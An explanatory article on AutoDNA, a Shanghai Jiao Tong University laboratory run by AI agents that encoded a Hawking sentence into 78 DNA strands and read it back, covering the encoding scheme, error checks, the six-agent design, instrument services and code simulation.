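# How AutoDNA's AI agents wrote a sentence into DNA and read it back

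## What AutoDNA did, and the background needed to follow it

AutoDNA is a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI programs plan the experiments and operate the instruments. In its showcase experiment, the researchers asked it, in everyday language, to store the sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change" in DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information in living things. AutoDNA encoded the sentence in the four chemical letters of DNA, built 78 short molecules to hold the encoded text, and kept them in a refrigerator. When the researchers asked for the sentence back, AutoDNA determined the order of the letters in the molecules and converted them back into text that matched the original exactly.

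According to the account *Nature* published in November 2026, all this took a little over 200 hours, or about eight and a half days. People still had to refill supplies and clear away waste.

### The team and the two published versions

A computer science group and a chemistry group at the university built the system together. Haibo Chen and Zhaoguo Wang lead the computer scientists, who belong to the Institute of Parallel and Distributed Systems, and Chunhai Fan and Fei Wang lead the chemists. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* (2026), the work also drew on the university's research centre for DNA storage.

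The team has described the experiment in two papers. The first, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, appeared in July 2025 as a preprint (a paper made public before a journal has reviewed it). The second appeared in *Nature*. Judging by the citation in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, its title differs only in the last word, which is "operations" instead of "engineering". China Science Daily's reporter, 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, dates the *Nature* paper to 4 November, while VnExpress, in *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026), gives 5 November, probably because of time zones.

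The numbers changed more between versions than the title did, so it matters which version a figure comes from. One of the units is the hardware step, which the researchers count each time a program calls an "atomic service". This is the developers' term for a basic function of an instrument. For example, a thermal cycler, which holds small tubes at chosen temperatures, has two atomic services, one to set the temperature and one to start.

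| | Preprint version (July 2025) | Nature version (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, writing and reading together | 162.9 hours | about 203.5 hours |
| Hardware steps | 9,365 | 11,382 |
| DNA strands | 78 | 78 |
| Instruments | 25 instruments | more than 20 types |
| Reported human help during the run | refilling reagents | clearing waste, refilling reagents and other supplies |

The left-hand column follows Wu and colleagues. For the Nature version, the hours and the description of human help come from 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). VnExpress specifies the supplies as fresh buffer solutions, new tubes and 108 extra pipette tips. The figures in the instruments row aren't comparable because one is the number of machines and the other is the number of kinds of machine.

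The 200 hours cover the whole experiment, from encoding the text to decoding it, not just writing the sentence into DNA. 江 gives the 11,382 operations as the total for the full cycle of writing and reading, as does EconoTimes in *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). Wu and colleagues don't divide their 162.9 hours between writing and reading either.

The Nature version took some 40 hours longer than the preprint version for the same number of strands, and it is not clear why. The instruments do not seem to have been slower, since the process averaged about 57 steps an hour in the preprint version and 56 in the Nature version, or close to one a minute. The extra time went into roughly 2,000 extra steps.

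### Why anyone would keep text in DNA

DNA is a chain molecule with four kinds of link. Each kind has a different base, which is adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) or thymine (T). In a cell, the order of the bases encodes instructions for making proteins, among other things. But a chemist can build a strand with the bases in any order, so the order can also encode a sentence. The resulting DNA is an ordinary chemical in a tube and is not alive. Turner points out that AutoDNA's demonstrations involved no cells or animals.

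Computers store text as bits, which are zeros and ones. DNA has four bases, so each base can stand for two bits. For example, A could mean 00, C 01, G 10 and T 11. The Hawking sentence begins with a capital I, which is 01001001 in the standard computer code for text. Split into pairs, those bits are 01, 00, 10 and 01, so the letter I becomes CAGC. At four bases per character, the sentence's 46 characters would need 184 bases. AutoDNA's code used more because it also needed bases to number the strands and to help catch errors.

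Wu and colleagues say DNA is attractive for storage because it packs information densely, lasts, and takes little energy to preserve. A single base, with its share of the chain, weighs about 5.5 × 10⁻²² grams, so at two bits per base, one gram of DNA could in theory hold around 450 exabytes, or 450 billion gigabytes. Practical schemes store far less because they use bases for numbering and error correction and keep many copies of each strand, but even a small fraction of that limit is a lot of data.

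Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Applications and perspective of artificial intelligence in non-silicon-based biological data storage* that DNA can remain stable for thousands of years and needs almost no energy for upkeep. (AutoDNA's tube was kept in a refrigerator, so this copy did use some energy.) These qualities are useful for archives, where data may go untouched for decades, but matter much less for files that people open every day. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which founded a research centre for this work in 2021, presents it on the centre's page, *Center for DNA Data Storage*, as a response to the rapid growth in the world's data, which today's storage media have trouble keeping up with.

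The main obstacle to DNA storage is the labour of getting data in and out. Zhao and colleagues list inefficient coding, errors and the cost of controlling them, and slow retrieval as obstacles. AutoDNA provides a 2026 figure for speed. In the Nature version, it took 203.5 hours to write and read back 46 characters, or nearly four and a half hours per character. At that pace, a one-megabyte file, about the size of a long novel in plain text, would take about 500 years.

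That last figure makes the technology look worse than it is, though. A machine can build many strands side by side, so a message ten times as long need not take ten times as long to write. The researchers were also testing whether their system could manage the whole procedure, and 46 characters were enough for that. Still, DNA is a very long way from replacing hard disks.

Cost is harder to quantify because Wu and colleagues give no price for their run. The process is expensive partly because AutoDNA builds its strands one base at a time. Each added base takes another round of enzyme, reagents and washing, while writing another bit to a hard disk costs almost nothing.

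### The five stages

Wu and colleagues divide DNA storage into five stages, and together these make up what the rest of this account calls the write-read cycle.

1. Encoding turns the digital text into sequences of bases, and it happens entirely in software.
2. Synthesis, the writing, builds real strands with those sequences.
3. Storage keeps the strands intact until somebody wants the data.
4. Sequencing, the reading, determines the order of the bases in the stored strands.
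5. Decoding reverses the encoding and gives back the text.

The list leaves out some steps. For instance, strands taken from storage need several rounds of preparation before they can go into a sequencing machine, with heating, purification and measurement on different instruments. Most of the difficulty for a robot is in the second and fourth stages, where the system has to move a few millionths of a litre of liquid at a time, in the right order, between machines from different makers.

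### Agents and laboratory robots

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. By itself it can describe an experiment but cannot perform one. It becomes an agent when developers give it a role, tools and the power to use them. Software around the model finds the commands in its output, carries them out, and returns the results as new text, which the model uses to produce its next command.

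In AutoDNA, the agents' tools include the lab instruments, which they control through the atomic services. Each service has a plain-language description that a model can use to work out what the machine does and write code that calls the service. Several agents share the work, including a planner, a literature searcher and a programmer. According to VnExpress, the researchers built the system on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

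Laboratory robots are much older than AutoDNA. A pipetting robot can dispense the same few microlitres thousands of times, and a robotic arm can carry a tube from a heater to a centrifuge. This is automation, in which machines carry out steps that people have specified. A system is autonomous only if it chooses the steps itself and works out what to do when one of them fails. An observer can easily confuse the two, because the robotic arm moves the same way in both cases.

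AI had begun to choose experiments for robots before the *Nature* paper appeared. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes one project that looked for cheaper ways to produce a protein. In two months, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, or about 600 a day, and cut the cost by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. That project repeated the same kind of test with a new recipe each time, whereas storing a sentence in DNA requires a long chain of different operations, in which a mistake on the second day can ruin the result on the eighth.

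The Shanghai team argues that earlier systems could not handle such chains because of their design. According to 江, experts usually configure the instruments, set out the procedure and set the rules for improving it, and only then bring in AI for particular jobs such as searching the literature or analysing data. Wu and colleagues call this an "add-on" architecture. Their example is a 2024 system of mobile robots that could do simple organic chemistry by following procedures its makers had defined beforehand. They call their own laboratory "AI-native", meaning that they designed the agents, the experimental procedures and the software interface to the instruments together, with the agents as the intended users.

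This description of competing systems comes from AutoDNA's developers, so it may not be impartial. AutoDNA was also not the first machine to write data into DNA and read it back, since the preprint's own reference list includes a 2019 demonstration of end-to-end automation of DNA data storage. If the Shanghai run was new, the novelty must lie in how much of the procedure the agents worked out for themselves.

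### Where the sentence comes from

The researchers credit their sentence to the physicist Stephen Hawking, as do many websites, but no original source for this exact wording is known.

The CEO Magazine, in *6 of Stephen Hawking's best quotes on humanity and intelligence*, attributes the sentence to the 2005 book *A Briefer History of Time*, but this is unconfirmed. The sentence was on the web under Hawking's name by 5 December 2011, when a blogger posted it without a source (jden, *Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change*).

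The closest match in what looks like Hawking's own prose is a slightly different line, "Intelligence is characterised as the ability to adapt to change", in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. The passage goes on to say that human intelligence came about through natural selection. The sentences just before the line are about editing genes, so it suits a DNA experiment better than the researchers may have realised. The passage probably comes from Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*. That book came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death, so it can't be where the blogger of 2011 found the line. Hawking may have used it earlier in a lecture or an interview.

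Sayings about intelligence and change tend to be credited to famous physicists, so the attribution to Hawking calls for some caution. A very similar saying circulates under Einstein's name. The blog Joyful Public Speaking, in *Did Albert Einstein once say that "The measure of intelligence is the* (2020), looked for that one in two standard reference works, including a 609-page collection of Einstein's quotations, and found it in neither. The evidence that Hawking said the sentence AutoDNA wrote into DNA is much stronger, but it falls short of proof.

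## How 46 characters became 78 DNA strands

Before AutoDNA could build any DNA, its software had to turn the letters into bases and cut the resulting sequence into pieces. The sentence needs roughly two hundred bases, but the strands in the preprint version are only eight bases long.

### From letters to bases

Computers store each character as a number. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, a capital I is 73 and a small n is 110. Each number fills one byte, which is eight bits, so the 46 characters of the sentence make 46 bytes, or 368 bits.

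The two-bit code from the previous section (A for 00, C for 01, G for 10, T for 11) turns the I into CAGC. The n is 01101110 in binary, which becomes CGTG, and the t is 01110100, which becomes CTCA. So "Int" becomes CAGCCGTGCTCA, and the other 43 characters follow in the same way. A decoding program applies the same table in reverse.

There are 24 ways to pair the four bases with the four two-bit values, and any of them works as long as the encoder and decoder use the same one. The DNA doesn't record which pairing was used. Wu and colleagues do not publish theirs, so the sequences here only illustrate how such a code works and probably differ from the ones in AutoDNA's tube.

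### What each strand holds

Wu and colleagues publish the layout of the strands. Each has four bases of index, three of data and one for "error correction", so the message takes up three of every eight bases.

The strands need an index because they are all mixed together in one tube, and the sequencer reads them in random order. Without an index, the decoder could not put the three-base fragments in order or even count them correctly. Three bases can form only 64 different combinations, so some of the 78 strands must carry the same data, and the decoder could not distinguish two such strands from two copies of one strand.

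Three index bases would give only 64 numbers, which is too few for 78 strands. Four give up to 256.

The bases for "Int", cut into threes, are CAG, CCG, TGC and TCA. If the numbering starts from zero and uses the same two-bit table, the first four indexes are AAAA, AAAC, AAAG and AAAT. The first strand then begins AAAACAG and the second AAACCCG, with the check base still to come. The second strand carries the last base of the I and the first two of the n, because the cuts don't line up with the letters.

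### Why 78 strands and not 62

At two bits per base, the sentence needs 184 bases of data, or 62 strands at three bases per strand. AutoDNA built 78, so something in its code required more bases. The preprint doesn't explain what. The most likely answer is a rule that no base may follow itself, although this is inferred from the published numbers and isn't a documented feature of the code.

The two example strands show why someone might want that rule. AAAACAG has four As in a row, and AAACCCG has three As and then three Cs. AutoDNA reads its strands with a nanopore sequencer, which passes each strand through a tiny hole and records changes in an electric current as the bases go by. *Oxford Nanopore Sequencing, a Promising Technology for Precision Diagnostics* explains that each measurement reflects several neighbouring bases at once. In a run of identical bases, the signal stops changing,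 so the software has to estimate how many went past. *A Deep Sequencing Strategy for Investigation of Virus Variants*, which used this kind of sequencer on a pig virus, cites earlier work that linked about 47 percent of the errors to such runs.

The standard way to avoid repeats comes from *Toward practical high-capacity low-maintenance storage of digital information in synthesised DNA* (Goldman, Bertone and colleagues, 2013). The method writes the data in base 3, with the digits 0, 1 and 2, and each digit selects one of the three bases that differ from the base before it. For example, 0, 1 and 2 could stand for C, G and T after an A; G, T and A after a C; T, A and C after a G; and A, C and G after a T. The letter I, number 73, is 02201 in base 3, which becomes CATAG if the preceding base is an A. After the same A, even four zeros become CGTA, with no repeats.

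Limiting a base to three options instead of four reduces its capacity from two bits to log₂3, or about 1.585 bits. To hold any 368-bit message, *k* of these bases must have at least as many combinations as there are possible messages, so 3ᵏ ≥ 2³⁶⁸. This gives *k* ≥ 368 / 1.585, or about 232.2, which rounds up to 233 bases. At three bases per strand, that takes 77.7 strands, which rounds up to 78.

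Other plausible codes give other totals:

| Rule for the data bases | Data bases needed | Strands needed |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per base | 368 | 123 |
| No repeats, whole message converted at once | 233 | 78 |
| No repeats, five base-3 digits per character | 230 | 77 |
| Up to three identical bases in a row | 205 | 69 |
| No restriction, two bits per base | 184 | 62 |

The one-bit code in the top row dates from 2012. *Key technologies for DNA storage*, a review by Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), explains that either A or C can stand for 0 and either G or T for 1, so the encoder can always choose between two bases to avoid awkward sequences. The row with 77 strands follows *Terminator-free template-independent enzymatic DNA synthesis for digital information storage* (Lee, Kalhor and colleagues, 2019), which gave every character five base-3 digits. Five digits have 243 combinations, enough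 for ASCII's 128 characters but not for all 256 values of a byte. Goldman and colleagues wanted to store any kind of file, so they used five digits for some bytes and six for others. Their method would also produce 78 strands if two to four of the sentence's 46 characters took six digits.

The four-base index is also consistent with the no-repeat rule. If the rule applies to the index, and every strand grows from a starter piece with the same last base, four bases have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, three more than the 78 AutoDNA needed. The layout would then be nearly full, since 81 strands hold about 385 bits, or 48 characters.

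The no-repeat code seems the more likely explanation, because the total of 78 strands follows from the length of the message alone. AutoDNA could instead have used the plain two-bit code for 62 strands and added 16 spare ones, from which a decoder could rebuild missing strands. Sixteen is a common choice in programming, but the only reason to assume it here is that it makes the total come out right, and the preprint's diagram shows no spare strands.

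The preprint's diagram shows the sentence with a full stop both before encoding and after decoding, which would make it 47 bytes, but gives its length as 46. The full stop is probably just punctuation in the diagram, because 47 bytes would need 80 strands under the no-repeat rule, not 78. The Nature version also has 78 strands, according to 网易科技, so the team may well have kept the same code.

AutoDNA may not have needed so strict a rule. Xu and colleagues say that errors increase once a run is longer than six bases, and the newest nanopores can resolve runs of up to nine, which is longer than a whole AutoDNA strand. Shanghai Jiao Tong chemists, including Fei Wang and Chunhai Fan from the AutoDNA project, have since published a looser rule. *Noise-immune and AI-enhanced DNA storage via adaptive partition mapping of digital data* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows up to three identical bases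 in a row. It uses groups of five bases, in which two bases have three options and the other three have all four. That gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 576 combinations, enough for nine bits (512 combinations), or 1.8 bits per base. With that rule, the Hawking sentence would have fitted on 69 strands.

### What one check base can do

The preprint labels the last base "error correction", which slightly overstates its function. A single base can reveal many errors but isn't enough by itself to correct them.

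Wu and colleagues don't give the formula for their check base, but a simple sum shows the principle. Count A as 0, C as 1, G as 2 and T as 3, add up the first seven bases, divide by four and keep the remainder. For AAACCCG the sum is 5 and the remainder is 1, so the check base is C and the full strand is AAACCCGC. (Under a no-repeat rule, the check base would have only three options and the sum would work in threes, but the limits would be much the same.)

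If the sequencer mistakes the G for a T, it reports AAACCCTC. The sum is now 6 and the remainder is 2, so the last base should be G. It is C, so the decoder detects an error. But it can't identify which base is wrong, because changing any one of the eight to a suitable letter would make the strand pass the check. If the sequencer also misreads one of the Cs before the T as an A, the two errors cancel out and the strand passes.

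Missing bases matter more here, because they were the most common error in AutoDNA's strands. Suppose AAACCCGC loses one of its Cs and becomes AAACCGC. The length alone gives this away, since every strand should have eight bases. The check base then adds something useful, because the sum comes right only if the missing base is a C. But the C could have stood in several places, and five different strands fit:

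- CAAACCGC
- ACAACCGC
- AACACCGC
- AAACCCGC
- AAACCGCC

Three of the five have a different index from the original, so a wrong guess could place the fragment in the wrong part of the sentence.

A code needs more landmarks to locate a missing base. Lee and colleagues added them to the message "Eureka!", which they wrote on four strands of 16 bases each. Four bases in each strand were "synchronization" bases, placed among the data bases so that the decoder could work out where bases were missing. They could recover the original strand by combining as few as ten damaged versions, each missing about 30 percent of its bases.

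Other codes spread the protection across strands. In one that Xu and colleagues describe, the encoder combines the bits of two strands into a third, so that any one of the three can be recovered from the other two. AutoDNA's 78 strands would have needed 39 more, and the total of 117 would have been too many for an index with 81 numbers. Xu and colleagues also write in their review that when most errors are missing bases, people usually rely on many physical copies of each strand. AutoDNA had such copies too, and the decoder could compare them.

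A check that only detects errors can still be useful if there are other good copies of the data. In 2013, Goldman and colleagues stored five computer files in DNA, including all of Shakespeare's sonnets, and wrote every stretch of data on four overlapping strands. They used this kind of check and threw away the strands that failed. They recovered four of the files without manual repair. The fifth had two gaps of 25 bases where all four overlapping strands were missing, so the researchers inferred the missing bases from the sequence on either side and inserted them by hand.

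AutoDNA's published layout has no such overlap, so losing every copy of one strand would have meant losing three bases of the message. For a single short sentence, a person could have tried all the possible combinations, at most 64, and kept the one that gave proper English. This wasn't needed, because AutoDNA read all 78 strands.

### How much room the message took

The 78 strands have 8 bases each, or 624 in total. They hold 368 bits of text, so the net density is about 0.59 bits per base, less than a third of the two-bit maximum. Most of the loss comes from the index, which takes up half of every strand.

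The table compares this with other schemes. It counts the index and any check bases, but not the extra pieces that chemists attach to strands for copying and sequencing.

| Scheme | Designed strands | Text or data bits per base |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDNA, preprint version | 78 strands of 8 bases | 0.59 |
| Lee and colleagues, "hello world!" | 12 strands of 8 bases | 1.00 |
| Lee and colleagues, "Eureka!" | 4 strands of 16 bases | 0.88 |
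| Goldman and colleagues, five files | 153,335 strands of 117 bases | 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 bases per strand | 1.62 |

The density figures for AutoDNA, Lee and Goldman are the size of the message divided by the number of bases. Goldman's code has the lowest density despite its long strands, because it stores everything four times. A low density may therefore result from a choice to protect the data rather than from a poor code.

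AutoDNA's low density, though, has more to do with its short strands than with safety. Suppose each strand had 16 bases, with three for the index, twelve for data and one for the check. The same 233 data bases would fit on 20 strands, few enough for a three-base index, which can number up to 27. The total would drop to 320 bases and the density would nearly double, to 1.15 bits per base. But each strand would take twice as many synthesis cycles to build, with twice as many chances to lose a base.

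The 2026 scheme by Li and colleagues uses longer strands, each with ten index bases and 90 data bases that hold 162 bits. The Hawking sentence would fit on three of them, but storing it that way would be risky because losing one strand could erase about 20 characters. The scheme has no check base. Li's team demonstrated it on pictures, where a lost strand leaves a small blemish that image-repair software can fill in.

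### What the planner contributed

According to Wu and colleagues, the planner agent designed the code and did the encoding and decoding "using its existing knowledge". The other agents helped it with the laboratory steps, but for the code it had only what the language model had learned in training. When asked to read the sentence, the planner reversed the code it had used for writing.

This was real work, but it was one of the easier parts of the job because good solutions had been in print for years. In 2013, Goldman and colleagues published a code with an index, an error check and no repeats. The "hello world!" experiment by Lee and colleagues is even closer to AutoDNA's design. They also used an enzyme to build strands with eight designed bases, gave each strand an address and wrote the data in base 3. Their strands had three address bases and five data bases, while AutoDNA's have a longer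 index, a check base and less room for data. A language model trained on scientific text was probably trained on both papers, or at least on descriptions of them.

If the planner did use a no-repeat code, it adapted a known method to a new message rather than inventing one. That still takes some competence, since the index has to be long enough and the pieces have to fit together again. Encoding is also a forgiving task for an AI system, because a program can encode a sentence, decode it and compare the result with the original in a fraction of a second. This check can reveal a mistake in the code before anyone uses any reagents.

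The preprint doesn't state who decided that the strands should have eight bases, a decision that shaped the code more than anything else. The agents had earlier tuned AutoDNA's synthesis procedure on an eight-base test strand, GTGTGTGT, and AutoDNA reused the procedure for the sentence. The planner may have chosen eight bases for that reason, or the researchers may have set the length beforehand.

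## From a plain-language request to a plan and robot code

Besides encoding the sentence, AutoDNA had to plan how to build the DNA strands and read them back, and then control the instruments that did the work. The researchers started all of this with two short requests.

### The requests

Wu and colleagues print both requests in the preprint. In the first, they ask AutoDNA to "Store Stephen Hawking's Quote" in DNA and give the sentence in full. The second is "Read from the DNA storing Stephen Hawking's Quote". Neither request mentions bases, enzymes or instruments.

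If the Nature version worked like the preprint version, the write-read cycle took two prompts, one for writing and one for reading. Press coverage can give the impression that there was only one. VnExpress reports that the agents design an experiment and carry it out from start to finish after a simple prompt from the operator. In its account of the storage run in the Nature version, the researchers gave one everyday instruction to make the DNA, and the sequencing came afterwards. 江 mentions user requirements for both writing and reading, which matches the preprint. Neither account quotes the prompts.

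This is a small correction, because any storage system needs a separate command to get the data back. It matters more that, in the preprint version, nobody had to add instructions along the way.

VnExpress also writes that the researchers used separate equipment for the sequencing. This probably means that one machine writes DNA and another reads it, not that the sequencing happened outside AutoDNA. In the preprint version, the sequencer is on the platform with the other instruments, and 网易科技 reports that AutoDNA coordinated both synthesis and sequencing in the Nature version.

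Anyone could have written the two storage requests for the Hawking sentence, but the request for AutoDNA's nucleic acid test required knowledge of the laboratory method. In that separate demonstration, AutoDNA looked for particular genetic material in eight samples. The user named the method, asked for a fluorescence reading every five minutes, and set 3,000 as the value above which a sample counted as positive.

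They could be so short partly because AutoDNA's developers had already given every agent a role, and the system already had descriptions of its instruments and a working procedure for building DNA.

A language model could have answered the second request correctly without any DNA, though, because the request names the quotation, the first request had spelled it out, and the sentence is widely quoted online under Hawking's name. Nothing suggests that this happened, since Wu and colleagues report that AutoDNA read all 78 strands and give error rates from the sequencing. But the exact match would have been more convincing if the message had been a string of random characters.

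### Six agents

The preprint version has six agents, which send each other messages in ordinary language.

The experiment planner receives the request and drafts one or more procedures. If the planner needs outside knowledge, the literature researcher searches scientific papers for methods and passes on what it finds. The planner then consults the reagent manager, which tracks the chemicals in stock, and drops any procedure the laboratory doesn't have the chemicals for.

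Next, the program developer turns the remaining procedures into code. A single agent, the hardware executor and validator, decides when each piece of code can run, runs it on the instruments, checks the results and reports them to the planner.

If the results are good enough, the work ends. Otherwise, the planner calls on the sixth agent, the hypothesis proposer, to suggest what went wrong. When a DNA synthesis experiment gave a low yield, for example, this agent proposed that the enzyme was working inefficiently. The literature researcher then looked for factors that might be responsible, such as temperature or reagent concentration, and the planner wrote a new procedure.

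网易科技 lists the same six jobs for the Nature version and describes the planner as the central agent, which chooses the other agents to suit the task, so the order above is typical but not fixed. In the nucleic acid test, the planner wrote a three-step procedure (mix the reagents, incubate them, measure the fluorescence) without the literature researcher because the method was simple.

People still refilled the reagents and other supplies, but according to 网易科技, the system reminded them when these were running low. The reminders may have come from the reagent manager, since that agent tracks stock.

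VnExpress names the underlying model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google released in 2025. Wu and colleagues don't name the model in the preprint, so it is unclear whether they changed models between the two runs.

If one model plays all the roles, as VnExpress's account suggests, the agents have the same training, so a mistaken assumption about chemistry could get past all of them even though they can check each other's work. This makes checks from outside the model, such as the stock list and the instrument readings, more valuable.

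### New plans and an old recipe

The planner divided the first request into encoding and synthesis, after which the strands went into the refrigerator. It divided the second into sequencing and decoding. The table shows which agents worked on each part in the preprint version and where each part's method came from.

| Part of the run | Agents involved | Source of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | planner | designed by the planner for this run |
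| Synthesis | planner, reagent manager, program developer, hardware executor and validator | archive of AutoDNA's earlier work |
| Sequencing | the same four and the literature researcher | planned for this run |
| Decoding | planner | the encoding method in reverse |

The hypothesis proposer doesn't appear in the preprint's diagram of the storage run. It had helped improve the synthesis procedure in an earlier experiment, and the researchers then added that procedure to the system's knowledge base. For the Hawking sentence, the agents retrieved the procedure and used it directly, so the literature researcher had nothing to look up for the writing half of the run.

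Most laboratories reuse procedures that work, although the reuse affects how much of the run counts as autonomous. The old procedure explained how to add a base to a strand, but not which base to add to which strand. With 78 strands of eight bases, AutoDNA needed a list of 624 bases and where each one went, and the program developer still had to write code for the instruments. A computer can make such a list easily, but a single mistake in it would put a wrong base into the message.

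For the reading half, the planner laid out five operations:

1. End-tailing, which attaches extra bases to the ends of the strands.
2. Amplification, which makes many copies of them.
3. Purification, which removes leftover chemicals.
4. Library preparation, which gets the DNA into the form that the sequencer needs.
5. Sequencing itself.

These operations required a heater, a thermal cycler, a magnetic rack, a fluorometer (which measures fluorescence), a centrifuge and the sequencer. A pipette and a robotic arm moved the liquids and tubes between them.

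All five operations are routine in molecular biology, and AutoDNA had probably done some of them before. In a multi-user demonstration that the preprint describes before the storage run, one user asked for a kind of end-tailing and another for library preparation. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the planner drew on those procedures. Even if it did, it had to put the operations in a workable order and make each output suit the next operation.

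### Atomic services

A chemist can follow an instruction such as "incubate the mixture", but a machine needs more detail. Translating a procedure into steps a machine can carry out usually takes people a long time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2026) describes this problem with its own robotic system, Big Kahuna. The scientist knows the experiment and an engineer knows the instrument, but each may know little about the other's subject, so they can take weeks to work out the steps for one experiment.

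In AutoDNA, the program developer does the engineer's part of this work using the atomic services. 网易科技 lists two such services for the pipette in the Nature version, "transfer" and "mix".

The program developer creates these services itself. It reads an instrument's technical documents, identifies the basic functions and writes each one as an object in the programming language Python. The object for the thermal cycler's temperature service might include a description like "sets the temperature of the block in degrees Celsius". According to 江, the services have a uniform code interface, so the agent can call a centrifuge in much the same way as a heater.

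An agent writing an experiment therefore doesn't have to deal with each manufacturer's low-level commands. It looks through the available services, picks the ones it needs and fills in the numbers.

The incubation step of the nucleic acid test shows how this works. The method, recombinase polymerase amplification, copies a chosen piece of genetic material at a constant temperature, and the fluorescence rises as copies build up. The planner's procedure had a step called "incubate". In the preprint, the program developer turned it into these lines of code:

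| Code | What happens in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| `robot.cap_tube(…)` | The robotic arm closes the tube. |
| `robot.move_tube(…)` | The arm carries the tube to the thermal cycler. |
| `thermal_cycler.set_temp(39)` | The thermal cycler goes to 39 °C. |
| `thermal_cycler.start(5)` | It holds that temperature for five minutes. |

The arm then takes the tube to the fluorometer for a reading. The dots in the code stand for details such as which tube to move and where to put it.

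Each of these calls counts as one hardware step, so step counts grow quickly. In the Nature version of the nucleic acid test, AutoDNA took an initial reading and then did five rounds of incubation and measurement. If in every round the arm moves the tube to the thermal cycler and then to the fluorometer, and each instrument starts once, the five rounds take 20 hardware steps, all from one short instruction. The 11,382 steps of the storage run are mostly small actions like these, not 11,382 decisions by the agents.

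### The code with and without the services

Wu and colleagues tested how much the services mattered by having the program developer write code for the nucleic acid test with and without them.

Without the services, the agent wrote pseudocode that no instrument in the laboratory could run. It made three calls to unspecified "equipment", one each to mix, incubate and read the fluorescence. With the services, the agent turned the same three steps into about ten calls to particular machines, and the code ran. The run gave positive results for the same samples as a test done by hand.

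The comparison shows that the agent needs a description of the instruments. This isn't very surprising, since a human programmer who had never seen the machines' commands couldn't have written working code either. A harder test would have had the agent write code directly from the original manuals, to show whether the atomic services are better than the documents the agent made them from. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test, or how many times they tried each condition.

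Still, the services describe different machines in the same terms, which raw manuals probably don't do, so an agent can notice when one machine can replace another.

In the demonstration with several users, for example, three people sent requests at the same time, for end-tailing, library preparation and a nucleic acid test. The program developer had written the library preparation code to use a heater, but the end-tailing experiment was already using it. The hardware executor and validator paused the work and reported the conflict. The program developer then rewrote the code to use the thermal cycler, which normally runs through a series of temperatures but can also hold just one. The hardware executor and validator added the instructions for moving the tubes and resumed the work. With this kind of scheduling, the three experiments took 303.9 minutes, compared with 472.7 minutes one after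 another.

The program developer writes each program as if it had the whole laboratory to itself. The hardware executor and validator manages the sharing and can also merge similar programs. If several programs need the same kind of liquid transfer, it places the tubes in a row so that a multichannel pipette can fill them in one movement. While the agents were working on the synthesis procedure, merging cut the total time from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7. The preprint's text describes two merged procedures, but its diagram shows four programs. Four seems more likely, since merging two could at best halve the time.

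Wu and colleagues don't say how the hardware executor and validator arranged the 78 strands of the storage run. Adding 624 bases one tube at a time would have been very slow, so it probably grouped the strands in a similar way.

### Catching mistakes before the robot moves

Code can run without errors and still ruin an experiment, for example by having a thermal cycler heat an empty tube. The published examples of how AutoDNA avoids such mistakes come from the nucleic acid test, not the DNA storage run, though there is some doubt about one of them, discussed below.

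In the preprint's first example, the planner wrote only "mix", "incubate" and "fluorescence", but the program developer added code for the robotic arm to close the tubes before the incubation. An open tube loses water at 39 °C, and the reactions are so small that even slight evaporation would change the concentrations. In the Nature version, according to 网易科技, each reaction consists of 42 microlitres of buffer solution, 5 of the sample and 3 of the liquid that starts the reaction, for a total of 50 microlitres, or about one drop of water.

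Wu and colleagues take the added step as evidence that the language model recognised the need for a closed tube. That may be right, since laboratory instructions often say to close tubes and the model's training data probably included such advice. But the list of services must have helped too, because it included closing a lid among the robotic arm's functions, which indicated that the tubes had lids.

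In the second example, the program developer corrected its own mistake. Its first draft left out a transfer of reagents, so the thermal cycler and the fluorometer would have worked on empty wells. The agent checked the code against the descriptions of how the instruments operate, found the gap and inserted the missing pipette call. An error like this could waste hours in a long experiment, because every later step would run normally with nothing in the tube.

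In both examples, the agent that wrote the code also improved it. The Nature version adds a check outside the language model by running the generated code in a simulation before AutoDNA uses the real instruments, as Turner also reports. According to 网易科技, the simulation tracks the liquid volume in each container and checks the instrument settings and the positions of the labware (tubes, plates and other containers). Wu and colleagues don't mention a simulation in the preprint, so the team may have added it later.

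James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, discusses the simulation in a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. According to 网易科技's account, the simulation revealed an error in the code for one experiment, which would have read the fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument. The account doesn't name the experiment. It was probably the nucleic acid test, which depends on fluorescence readings, but the storage run also used a fluorometer.

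Simulations are good at finding this type of error because they only need to keep simple records. For example, the program has made an error if it puts 50 microlitres into a tube and then tries to take out 60, or if it takes a reading from an instrument with no sample in it.

Other mistakes are harder to find this way. If the code left out the 5 microlitres of sample, the tube would contain 45 microlitres, which is physically possible. The simulation could detect the error only if it also had a record of what the reaction should contain. A record of volumes and positions also couldn't predict that an enzyme has gone bad, or that the tiny magnetic beads that hold the growing strands will stick together. Wu and colleagues suspect that clumping beads caused most of the missing bases in their DNA, and the robot code may have had no errors.

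The simulation can also serve as a safety measure against mistakes in carrying out an experiment, but it doesn't check whether the experiment is a good idea.

### Could another laboratory use it?

AutoDNA's services describe the machines in one room in Shanghai. In the same commentary, Zou points out that manufacturers use different programming interfaces, so an automated procedure from one laboratory may not work in another. According to 网易科技's summary, he calls for an industry standard for connecting AI agents to instruments and warns that without one, every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project.

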